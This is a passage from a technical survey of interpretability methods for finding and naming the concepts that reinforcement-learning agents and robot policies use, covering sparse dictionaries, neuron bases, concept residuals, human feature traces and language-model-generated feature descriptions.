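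Karvonen and colleagues admit that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". A high score shows only that the dictionary contains what the researchers expected. A low score is still informative, because a dictionary that misses pieces the network certainly tracks will probably miss less obvious things too.

Both scores also treat each position separately. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) instead targets concepts that span a sequence of positions, like those Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero's search.

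### Are the dictionaries useful?

With no list of correct concepts to check a dictionary against, one way to evaluate it is to test whether it helps with a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this with probes on language models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained some probes on ordinary activations and others on autoencoder features. If the features correspond to real concepts, they should help most when there are few examples or the labels are unreliable.

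Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder probes would not help a practitioner who tried every method and kept whichever did best on validation data. Adding the probes slightly lowered the average result under normal conditions and brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The features also generalised badly. One that identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English did not respond to the French translation at all. An earlier reported advantage for features seems to have come partly from a weak baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined information from all the words in a text, the features won on 19.6% of datasets, but this fell to 8.7% against a better baseline.

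Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these results but argue that probing is the wrong task for dictionaries, because the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so ordinary probes should be expected to do better. Peng and colleagues think dictionaries are valuable when the concept is unknown, because they produce a long list of candidates that a researcher can filter by some criterion. In one of their examples, researchers asked which properties of a headline predict how many readers engage with it, and dictionary features produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several other methods. In another, a language model writing a rhyming couplet had a feature for "rabbit" active before it began the line that ended with that word.

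They add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Once a researcher has used a feature to form a hypothesis about headlines, they can label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the feature. An error in the feature then wastes some time but doesn't corrupt the result.

This is a good argument, and it fits the aim of finding concepts that nobody listed. But Kantamneni and colleagues had also tested something close to discovery. One feature led them to notice that, in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, a cue that a probe could exploit. Another led them to sentences that a standard grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct. Both are the kind of unexpected finding that Peng and colleagues have in mind, but Kantamneni and colleagues reached the same conclusions by examining what activated an ordinary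 probe.

But the researchers looked at the features first, and a flaw is easier to find with a simple tool once you know it exists. Kantamneni and colleagues also grant that a single probe gives one overall direction, while a dictionary can separate several independent cues. I expect that to matter for agents, where a shortcut may be one cue among many, but the robot study doesn't show it. Its researchers used features much as Peng and colleagues recommend, by listing candidates and selecting among them with an outside criterion, but a principal component did almost as much damage as the selected feature.

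### Reading neurons after all

In late 2026 several researchers questioned whether dictionaries are needed. Cammarata, who had earlier worked with Hilton on the CoinRun agent, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Hardly any neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

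Other studies give the idea some support in language models:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the active parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%.
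- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output instead of only what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The Anthropic result suggests how both sides could have been looking at the same neurons. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things across a large collection of texts, and so look like a mixture, but respond to only one of them at a time.

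The claim remains contested. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number, so explaining a single prediction involves more neurons as models grow. In one family, the biggest model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

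None of these studies examined a reinforcement-learning agent, although the CoinRun factors that lay close to single channels are consistent with their findings. Using neurons would simplify concept discovery. They come with the network, so nobody has to choose a dictionary size or a sparsity limit, and switching one off involves no reconstruction error. They also seem good enough for some practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons without extra training to detect harmful text and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anyone who trains a dictionary on a policy should now compare it with the policy's own neurons.

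### The six choices in sparse dictionaries

1. Data. Jin and colleagues trained the dictionaries for π0.5's backbone on every input position, including padding and the slots for a camera that the robot didn't have. On the meaningful positions alone, variance explained ranged from 85.2% to 99.5% across layers, compared with 96.3% to 99.6% on all of them.
2. Layer. Even within a layer there is a choice of where to attach the dictionary. At OpenVLA's layer 31, on one suite, reconstructing the output of the layer's neurons preserved 83% success, and reconstructing the running total that passes between layers preserved 67%. The researchers chose the running total because single features had larger effects there.
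3. Objective. The dictionaries in the robot study never saw the policy's movements during training. An objective that also penalised changes in those movements might have exposed the problem at layer 16 much earlier, but as the rule game shows, it would make any agreement between features and actions less surprising.
4. Number of concepts. The π0.5 dictionaries had exactly as many features as the layer had activations, so they couldn't list more concepts than that, which was the original reason for using dictionaries. OpenVLA's were eight times as wide as the layer, but at layer 16 only 3.1% of the features, about 1,000, were ever active.
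5. Inspection. Jin and colleagues could afford to test only three to five features per ranking. The random feature that raised the bowl by 6.1 cm suggests that useful ones lie outside these short lists, and retraining OpenVLA's dictionary with another seed changed most of the top five.
6. Names. A vision-language model described OpenVLA's events, but it had to assign each one to a phase from a fixed list of six, such as "contact" or "post-grasp". These labels belong to the events, and the features themselves stayed unnamed. Automatic names can also be plainly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian things almost perfectly, and its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

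## Asking people and language models for the concepts that are missing

Sparse dictionaries return unnamed features, often thousands of them. Another approach starts from a short list of named concepts and asks a person or a language model for more when the list proves inadequate. The new concepts come with names, and people can often judge whether they are relevant. But this approach requires a way to detect that a concept is missing, and some well-known systems never check whether one is.

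### The loop

1. Choose a provisional vocabulary and train a policy that uses it.
2. Look for evidence that the vocabulary is inadequate.
3. Ask a person or a language model for a new concept.
4. Ground the concept, by collecting examples of its value and training a model to predict it from the agent's observations.
5. Retrain the policy with the larger vocabulary and go back to step 2.

Step 2 determines how much vocabulary circularity the loop avoids. A signal from the agent can reveal a gap that nobody suspected, but someone still has to work out which concept would fill it.

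### Information that bypasses the bottleneck

If a policy performs much better with a residual channel, which carries unlabelled values past the concepts, the concepts probably leave out something useful.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a game of tag. A team of simulated robots defends a location against an equal number of attackers, and a robot can remove an opponent by tagging it from close by while facing it. The full vocabulary had five types of concept: whether an opponent is in range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to pursue, and the relative orientation and position of each opponent. These are the defenders' win rates with two robots on each side:

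| Policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No concepts | 19% |
| Range, strategy and target | 23% |
| Range, strategy and target, plus a residual | 51% |
| All five types of concept | 83% |

Adding the residual more than doubled the win rate, which correctly indicated that the shorter list was inadequate. The researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it. In a new task, the 23 unlabelled numbers in the residual would show only that something was missing.

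The signal is also unreliable. The 51% is an average over two training runs with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. With five robots on each side, the policy with a residual won 32% of its games, about the same as the policy without concepts, while the policy with the full vocabulary won 78%. A residual can therefore fail to learn the missing information, and a small gain from adding one doesn't show that the list is complete.

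Zabounidis and colleagues then ran the two-a-side policies on real robots, which moved differently from the simulated ones, and played 20 games with each. Correcting the concept values at every step raised the full-vocabulary policy's win rate from 25% to 95%, while the win rate of the policy with a residual fell from 10% (two wins) to 0%. Correcting only orientation and position raised the full-vocabulary policy to 80%. The other policy had no labelled slot for either, so missing concepts also limit how much a person can repair.

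### When the residual repeats the concepts

A residual can also carry information that the concepts already contain. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) measured this with image classifiers in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. In one dataset, CIFAR-100, the classifier chooses among 100 classes, and the only concept is which of 20 broader groups the image belongs to. Each group contains five classes, so a classifier that knows only the group can be right at most 20% of the time. The researchers replaced the predicted group with the correct one, and then with the prediction for another image chosen at random.

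| Classifier | Own concepts | Correct concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 11% | 20% | 1% |
| Plain residual | 60% | 72% | 59% |
| Residual with whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% |
| Residual with mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% |

With a plain residual, wrong concepts barely affected accuracy. The classifier relied almost entirely on the unlabelled residual, even though its concept layer looked informative. Whitening, which removes linear correlations between the concepts and the residual, did not change this. The tag-playing robots used whitening too, so their residual may also have repeated some of the concepts.

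Mutual information is zero only when two quantities are completely independent, so penalising it can also remove non-linear overlap. The penalty uses a second network, q, that predicts the residual r from the concepts c. It estimates the overlap as

average of log q(r | c) over real pairs − average of log q(r | c) over mismatched pairs.

If the concepts help to predict the residual, real pairs score higher and the penalty is positive. Training with this penalty made the classifier depend on its concepts, and the residual then comes closer to holding only the missing information. It would be sensible to apply clustering or a sparse dictionary to that residual.

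Adding a residual can improve accuracy even when no important concept is missing. On a dataset of bird species, a classifier with no residual was 99% accurate when the researchers gave it the correct concept values, so the vocabulary wasn't missing anything important. (They had given all birds of a species the same concept labels, which makes the task easier.) With its own predicted values, the classifier was 75% accurate, and a residual raised this to 79%, presumably by compensating for errors in the predictions. Accuracy with correct concept values is a better test of a vocabulary, and for CIFAR-100 it was 20%.

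This compensation can make corrections harmful. Suppose a Pong policy's only concept is "ball high", and the policy always predicts it wrongly near the far wall. The residual could learn to signal "near the far wall", and the action selector could learn to reverse the concept there. If a person then corrects the concept, the selector still reverses it and the paddle moves the wrong way.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that correcting only some of a model's concepts can do arbitrarily large harm, even when two proposed safeguards hold almost exactly. The first is that the residual contains all the task information the concepts lack, and the second is that information about each concept stays in that concept's own slot. In their experiments with supervised models, the harm was greater when the concept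 vocabulary was less complete. They reduced the harm substantially by also penalising any rise in error as concepts are corrected one after another. A correction that makes a policy worse therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the policy's vocabulary is incomplete.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead let a correction to a concept also update the residual. Their model learns a joint Gaussian distribution over concepts and residual values, and recalculates the expected residual when a concept changes. This makes corrections more useful but doesn't reveal what the residual represents. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that there is still no general framework for interpreting unknown concepts and adding them safely.

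None of these tests would reliably detect the shortcut in ordinary Pong. SCoBots played well without the enemy in their vocabulary, so a residual would have added little to the score, even if the policy used it to follow the enemy's paddle.

### Corrections that known features can't explain

People sometimes reveal a missing concept by objecting to what a robot does. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. If the robot's only concepts are the cup's height above the table and its angle, they can't explain the push.

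Most methods for learning from corrections estimate which of the robot's hypotheses about the person's goal is most likely. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) adds a test of whether any of them explains the correction well. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, used the test to decide when to request a new feature, which here means a number between 0 and 1 that describes the robot's situation.

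The robot's reward R is a weighted sum of its known features, with weights θ. The model assumes that a person chooses the corrected path τ with probability

P(τ | θ, β) = exp(β R(τ)) / ∫ exp(β R(τ′)) dτ′,

where the integral covers all possible corrected paths. A high β means that the person nearly always chooses paths the known features rate highly. A β near 0 means that, as far as those features show, the choice might as well be random. The method estimates β from the correction. If it is above a threshold, the robot adjusts its weights as usual, and if it is below, the robot requests help with a new feature.

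The person teaches the feature with "feature traces". For the laptop, they place the robot's hand above it and then move the hand away until the distance seems safe. A neural network φ learns to give higher values to earlier states in the trace, using the probability

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Every pair of states in a trace is a training example, so a trace of 39 states, the average in one experiment, gives 741 comparisons. Other comparisons train the feature towards similar values at the start of every trace and similar values at the end. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then updates the weight to account for the original push.

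Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with one feature missing from each of three tasks. They compared it with a method that learns a reward from full demonstrations of the task. That method also had the known features and received more data, but the reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested.

Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each feature. The features they taught were much closer to the truth than untrained ones and did not differ statistically significantly from features taught by experts. Rewards built with these features also beat rewards learned from expert demonstrations.

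However, all twelve participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach and supplied the corrections. The study therefore shows that people can ground a concept they have been given, but not that an ordinary user would notice the problem, work out which concept was missing and teach it. Bobu and colleagues add that some concepts, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to demonstrate this way.

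The signal has other limits. A clumsy push could also lower β, and people correct only behaviour that looks wrong, so they would have no reason to correct an agent that wins at Pong by following the enemy's paddle. Finally, the method learns what the person wants the robot to take into account, which may have little to do with what an existing policy computes.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn before they start work. In that case, the person teaches each feature separately and then teaches the combined reward. No unexplained correction starts the process, so the person has to know in advance which features matter, which is the original problem.

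### Equal concept values, different action values

The abstraction error of Raman and colleagues is a more direct signal, because it measures how much action values differ between states with the same concept values. In their ring of four states, the agent could reach a return of 9.5 with the concept "even" and 9.1 with "divisible by 3".

The test finds the problem by comparing action values. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, but "divisible by 3" is false in both, so its abstraction error is 1.9, compared with 0 for "even". The bound on the lost return is 380 here, although the actual loss is at most 0.9 from any starting state. The pair of states that produced the error is more informative than the bound, because a person could look at states 1 and 2 and ask what distinguishes them.

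This evidence comes from the values of actions, not from anyone's expectations about the task. But it requires accurate estimates of those values and data that include both states. Ordinary games of Pong would contain few pairs of states that reveal the shortcut.

Raman and colleagues use the idea to choose concepts instead of looking for missing ones. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), starts with a bank of true-or-false concepts and selects at most k of them. For each pair of states, D is the largest difference in action value, and Y can be 1 only if at least one selected concept separates the pair. DRS minimises

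Σ D(s, s′) (1 − Y(s, s′)),

so it pays a penalty of D for every pair that it leaves together. It must also separate at least a given share of the pairs whose best actions differ, normally 75%.

They tested DRS on five tasks, selecting a quarter of the bank each time, and compared it with random selection and two simple ranking methods. With perfect concept values, its normalised reward was higher than that of the best alternative by 159% in the pole-balancing task CartPole, 28% in the grid world MiniGrid, 5% in the game Boxing and 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing. It did poorly in Pong. In MiniGrid, DRS usually selected three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, while the ranking methods left out the direction concepts.

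The theoretical guarantee that DRS finds the smallest possible abstraction error doesn't apply to these results. The proof requires DRS to separate pairs strictly in order of D and sets the 75% requirement to zero, but in the experiments Raman and colleagues dropped the ordering rule and kept the requirement because this worked better. The guarantee also weakens by 4δ if each action-value estimate is off by up to δ.

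DRS can choose concepts well from a bank but can't add new ones. To keep the calculation manageable, it merges states that agree on every concept in the bank. Differences between those states could show that the bank lacks a concept, so merging them removes the evidence before selection begins. An auditor could compare the states' action values before the merge and show the pairs that differ most to a person or a language model. DRS would then serve as the detection step of the loop.

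Predicate invention, a related approach in robotics, looks for concepts that a planner is missing. A predicate is a true-or-false statement that the planner uses, such as "the cup is on the shelf". If an action succeeds in one state and fails in another, but every known predicate has the same value in both, the planner can't predict the difference. In language-guided versions, a person or a language model proposes a predicate that might explain it, such as "the lid is closed", and a program or vision model determines when it is true. The planner can then check whether the new predicate predicts the action's success, but this method can't find an explanation that neither the person nor the language model proposes.

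### Language and vision models as proposers

*CDE* takes its concepts from a description of the task. Given "Open the microwave door", the language model GPT-4 returned a single object to interact with, "microwave door handle". A vision model, Grounded-SAM2, then marked the handle's pixels in images from the robot's wrist camera. CDE uses this marked area, called a segmentation mask, as the concept.

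The policy learns an internal representation from which another network must reconstruct the mask, which the policy itself doesn't receive as input. The policy earns extra reward where the reconstruction is poor, which encourages the robot to explore unfamiliar views of the object. After training, the robot no longer needs the vision model.

The masks were often bad. The table shows their average overlap with the correct mask, where 1 is a perfect match.

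| Task | Mask overlap |
|---|---|
| Lift an object | 0.910 |
| Flip a switch | 0.657 |
| Open a microwave | 0.228 |
| Open a cabinet | 0.170 |
| Turn a knob | 0.007 |

Even so, *CDE* reports better results than all the alternatives on every task except the cabinet. On a real robot arm, the policy succeeded in eight of ten attempts at lifting, the task with by far the best masks.

If the masks used in training were as bad as those in the table, the policy learned from a "knob" concept that almost never covered the knob. The training masks may have been better, because in training the vision model marked the object in the first image and tracked it from there, while in the overlap test it marked each image separately. The extra reward for exploring may also have helped even when the mask was wrong. Either way, better performance doesn't show that the policy represents the object in the concept's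 name.

CDE also has no step that detects a missing concept. GPT-4 lists the objects once, before training, and isn't asked again, whatever the agent later does. The wording of the request matters too. If asked which objects to interact with in Pong, a language model would probably name the ball and the player's own paddle. It could easily leave out the enemy's paddle, the object that mattered most, because the player never touches it.

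### Cheaper labels for concepts already chosen

Grounding a concept can be expensive. A concept-based policy normally needs the correct concept values for every state it meets in training, which can mean millions of labels. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced this by repeating three steps:

1. The current policy plays, and the algorithm keeps a random sample of states so that they aren't nearly identical.
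2. Several models predict the concepts in each state, and an annotator labels the states on which the models disagree most.
3. The concept part of the policy trains on the new labels. The algorithm then freezes it and trains the rest by reinforcement learning.

With perfect labels, LICORICE reached nearly the maximum reward in five environments, using 300 to 5,000 labels. An earlier method with no limit on labels used 1 million to 15 million.

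Ye and colleagues also replaced the human annotator with GPT-4o. The resulting policies reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid worlds, but less than 25% in Pong, Boxing and an image-based version of CartPole. In Pong, 87% of GPT-4o's labels were wrong. Many of Pong's concepts have hundreds of possible values, and some require comparing several frames. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

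People choose all of LICORICE's concepts in advance, so better labelling would not make it a discovery method. Disagreement between the models shows uncertainty about the value of a listed concept. If the list omits the enemy's paddle, the models can agree about the ball in every frame without revealing the omission.

### Relevance to people and relevance to the policy

A person can reject a useless proposal immediately. Clustering found "the oxygen bar is flickering" as a concept in Seaquest, but nobody would suggest it as an important one. A named concept is also easy to test, because researchers can label new examples of it and change its value in the policy. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, did this with concepts chosen by designers and could identify "lazy" agents that contributed little to their team.

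But the same judgement can exclude concepts that a policy uses, such as the distance between the Pong paddles, and a language model's proposals reflect how people usually write about a task. AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans would be particularly hard to propose, because researchers were searching for plans that human players lacked.

The loop measures success by whether the score improves after retraining, but an improvement shows only that the concept is useful to the new policy. To find out whether the original policy used the concept, researchers have to look for it in that policy's activations and intervene on them, as in the Sokoban study.

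### The six choices in asking for concepts

1. Data. The states worth labelling change as the policy improves. When Ye and colleagues collected all their CartPole labels in one round instead of several, the policy reached only 53% of the maximum reward, compared with 100%.
2. Layer. The equivalent choice here is which inputs a new concept can use. Bobu and colleagues had 27 numbers for positions and orientations, but training on both kinds together picked up accidental correlations. They therefore gave each feature only one kind, which required knowing roughly what the missing feature was.
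3. Objective. A feature trace rewards any quantity that falls along the path. If a person always lifts the robot's hand while moving it away from the laptop, "close to the table" fits as well as "close to the laptop".
4. Number of concepts. In CartPole, Raman and colleagues' policies could not score above 38 out of 100 with two concepts, but reached 77 with three when the concept predictions were 95% accurate. A limit meant to keep a policy readable can make it look as if the right concepts are missing from the bank.
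5. Inspection. Raman and colleagues' Pong recordings contained 1,951 distinct combinations of concept values, which makes about 1.9 million pairs. A person can examine only a few, so whoever ranks the pairs largely decides which gaps people will notice.
6. Names. In the grid world DoorKey, GPT-4o's labels were wrong 30% of the time, and the trained policy's concept values were wrong 31% of the time. The policy still earned 83% of the maximum reward, so a good score can hide a large gap between a concept's name and its value.

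## Giving discovered concepts names and meanings

A person who proposes a concept starts with a name and then finds examples, whereas discovered clusters, factors and features start as numbers that somebody has to interpret. A name can be wrong about when a feature is active, or right about that but misleading about what the feature does. Most naming methods test only whether the name correctly describes when the feature is active. In one robot policy, a feature that accurately predicted movement in one direction pushed the arm in the opposite direction.

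### Looking at the strongest examples

The simplest way to name a feature is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and write down what they have in common. Hilton and colleagues labelled the CoinRun factors this way. The method works best when the examples are pictures or sentences that a person can understand at a glance.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, point out that a feature's strong activations tend to occur on a few similar-looking frames, while its weak ones spread over many kinds of frame. A name based on the strong activations may therefore be wrong for most of the inputs the feature responds to. They also object that researchers who name features by watching recordings often don't test the names on other recordings.

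### Descriptions written by a language model

Nobody can look through examples for tens of thousands of features, so researchers have handed the job to language models. According to Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI first automated the procedure in 2023 for single neurons in the language model GPT-2, and Bricken and colleagues then applied it to sparse dictionaries. It has three steps:

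1. A language model reads the strongest examples and writes a description.
2. A second model, which sees only the description, predicts how active the feature will be on new text.
3. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activity.

Two common versions of the score simplify the second step. In detection, the model predicts which sentences activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of its descriptions are faithful. If half of the test sentences activate the feature, guessing would score 0.5, so a typical description is about halfway between guessing and perfect prediction.

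One of those descriptions refers to "a wide variety of conversational and narrative fragments" but doesn't mention English, although the researchers had classed the feature as specific to English. A property that all the examples share is easy to overlook, because nothing in the examples contrasts with it.

More fundamentally, as Bills and colleagues acknowledged, a high score doesn't show whether a description captures what the feature responds to or something that usually occurs with it. In ordinary Pong, the enemy's paddle follows the ball, so "the ball is high" would score almost perfectly for a feature that tracks the paddle. The score would drop only on data where the paddle and ball moved separately. Descriptions can also score about as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one, which the next section discusses.

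Some methods remove hard-to-interpret features before calculating a score. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model grade each feature from 1 to 5 for consistency, with instructions to reject any feature whose strongest activations mix unrelated meanings. This gives a cleaner set of features, but a score for that set doesn't apply to the whole dictionary.

### Turning activations directly into sentences

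In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which doesn't use a dictionary. One copy of a language model turns an activation h into a short English text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖². The text replaces the feature strengths in a sparse autoencoder. On three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variance.

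Šekrst and Geld argue that this objective rewards a text for identifying an activation, whether or not the text explains it. In their example, a text states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first claim to identify the activation. If so, replacing the second claim with a false account of the activation's purpose would barely change the score.

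The case studies show that the words in these texts can correspond to something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text for a model about to write a rhyme, then added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The line ended in "mouse" about half the time. This intervention was needed because the reconstruction score alone could not have established the correspondence.

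Training also introduces the designers' expectations. Both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text that came before each activation. A penalty then keeps the first copy's writing close to the style of those summaries, since the two copies could otherwise develop a code that people can't read. These choices make the texts readable, but they may also make them resemble what Claude expected a model to be thinking about.

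### Matching neurons to logical formulas

A logical formula describes a neuron more precisely than a sentence does. The researcher defines a set of basic true-or-false concepts, called atoms, and a program searches for the combination of atoms that best matches the neuron's activations. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced this method for image and text classifiers, and *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) applied it to agents.

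Jiang and colleagues recorded 10,000 states from each game and counted a neuron as active whenever its value was above zero. They compared the set A of states in which the neuron is active with the set C in which a formula is true, using the Jaccard similarity

J = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. There are too many formulas to try them all, so a beam search starts with the atoms, joins them using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats up to a length of five atoms.

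In Blackjack, the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The atoms were each possible player total, each card the dealer might show, and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11. One neuron matched "the player has 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21" with a similarity of 0.92, and its connections favoured stopping over taking another card. In the spacecraft game LunarLander, a neuron matched "the left leg or the right leg is touching the ground".

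These labels look sensible, but their similarity scores need careful reading. One Blackjack neuron scored 0.89 for "the total is not 9, 10 or 11", which is true of most hands. If a neuron is active in 90% of states and an unrelated formula is true in 90% of states, their similarity is about 0.82. The length limit can also make a label incomplete. Another neuron's formula, "6, 7, 8, 9 or 10", uses all five places, so it could not include a total of 5 or 11 even if the neuron also responded to one of them.

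To test the labels, Jiang and colleagues changed the state so that a formula became false. Lowering the player's total from 20 to 14 switched off the first Blackjack neuron, and the agent took a card instead of stopping. The neuron's response is evidence for its label, but the new action is much weaker evidence that the neuron influences the agent's choice, because any competent player would take a card with 14 against a dealer's 9. Their other two Blackjack tests have the same problem, since the agent switched to the move that standard strategy recommends. Setting the neuron's value directly, without changing the cards, would have been a better test of its influence.

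### Why combinations don't escape the list of atoms

Combining atoms greatly increases the number of available labels. Three atoms for Pong ("the ball is high", "the ball is moving left" and "the player's paddle is high") have eight possible combinations of true and false, so AND, OR and NOT can express 256 different concepts, though none of them can refer to the enemy's paddle.

As with any fixed vocabulary, a formula can't separate two states in which every atom has the same value, however long the formula is.

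This problem isn't visible in Blackjack because the atoms specify the whole observation, so a long enough formula could describe any neuron. LunarLander's atoms come close to specifying the whole observation, since they divide all of the spacecraft's measurements into intervals. Camera images have no such complete list of atoms, and Jiang and colleagues cite the manual design of atoms as a limitation.

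When the available concepts don't include the one a neuron responds to, the closest match can be a misleading name. Mu and Andreas described neurons in an image classifier using 1,105 concepts that people had marked in photographs, such as "water" and "fire escape". The average similarity between a neuron and its description was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. The longer formulas corrected some misleading names. For example, they showed that a neuron matched to "bullring" responded to sports fields in general.

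Another neuron's best short formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These things have little in common except vertical rails. Nobody had marked rails in the photographs, so the program could not have produced that concept, but a person reading the formula could work it out. Mu and Andreas judged 88 neurons in a sample to have a coherent meaning, and 28 of those had formulas whose words had no obvious connection.

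An odd list like this is a useful sign that the vocabulary has a gap. A low similarity is harder to interpret because the neuron may be noisy, the vocabulary may lack the concept, or the search may have failed. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that beam search can miss the best formula. An exact search would at least rule out a search failure.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes the need for hand-marked photographs. The user types a list of concepts, an image model marks where each one appears, and the search proceeds as before. For the strongest activations of one classifier's neurons, the average similarity was 0.079, compared with 0.070 using human markings. A user who suspects vertical rails can now add them and search again. But the user still has to think of them, and the quality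 of an atom depends on how accurately the image model marks it. In *CDE*, for example, the vision model almost completely missed the knob it was meant to find.

Mu and Andreas also found that the image classifier was more accurate when the neurons whose formulas matched them more closely were active, but a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate when such neurons were active (a correlation of −0.60). Simple formulas matched the second network's neurons well because those neurons implemented crude rules, such as treating certain verbs as a sign of contradiction. The neurons that are easiest to name may therefore be a good place to start looking for shortcuts.

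### Naming features when the output is a movement

Jin and colleagues explain that language models have two advantages for naming concepts that robot policies lack. The first is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an internal direction and lists the words that direction makes more likely. If a direction promotes "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", a person can guess its meaning. For a robot policy, the same calculation gives changes in motor commands, such as a slight turn of the wrist, which have no obvious names.

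The second is that a name is easy to check. A researcher can amplify a feature and read what the language model writes. A robot has to make many correct movements before anything recognisable happens, so each check takes a complete attempt at the task. A change in movement may also be noise. Similar movements can serve different purposes. For example, a robot may grasp an object and later release another in nearly the same place. Jin and colleagues write that the meaning of their individual features "remains unclear".

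Ahmed and colleagues take a stricter approach. Before looking at any features, they fix a list of concepts that the simulator can label automatically. State concepts include "the bowl is grasped", and decision concepts include "the gripper closes next". A feature f can take the name of concept c only if it passes three tests:

- Precision, the share of f's activations on which c is true, is at least 0.9.
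- Recall, the share of c's occurrences on which f is active, is at least 0.05.
- The feature is active at least 50 times.

If several names qualify, the rule selects the one with the highest recall. It also tries four thresholds for counting a feature as active, to account for the difference between weak and strong activations. The name must then pass the same tests on new episodes, and the feature must activate in at least five of them, with no more than half of its activations coming from any one episode.

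OpenVLA is a robot policy that writes its movements as tokens. Depending on the set of tasks, between 15 and 31 of the 16,384 features in its dictionary kept a decision name when the robot started from new positions, and another 13 to 28 kept a state name. No single neuron kept a name, and neither did any feature from an untrained copy of the policy. The surviving names are precise but can be very incomplete. For example, a feature named "the gripper closes next" may be inactive 95% of the times the gripper closes.

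A feature that passes these tests is active at the right times. To find out what the features do, Ahmed and colleagues held single features at a high value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, the robot then moved as the feature's name suggested for 12 of 14 directions. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while holding other features at a high value had little effect.

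In π0.5, the policy with a separate action expert, the result was the reverse. Holding the feature named for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, whereas holding random features raised it to 48%. Ahmed and colleagues maintain that the name is correct, because probes trained on labelled data point the same way, and they attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. Perhaps the feature restrains a movement that other parts of the network have started. The name correctly predicts when the arm will move along +x, but an engineer who amplified the feature to produce that movement would reduce it instead.

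### Hypotheses about a Diplomacy agent

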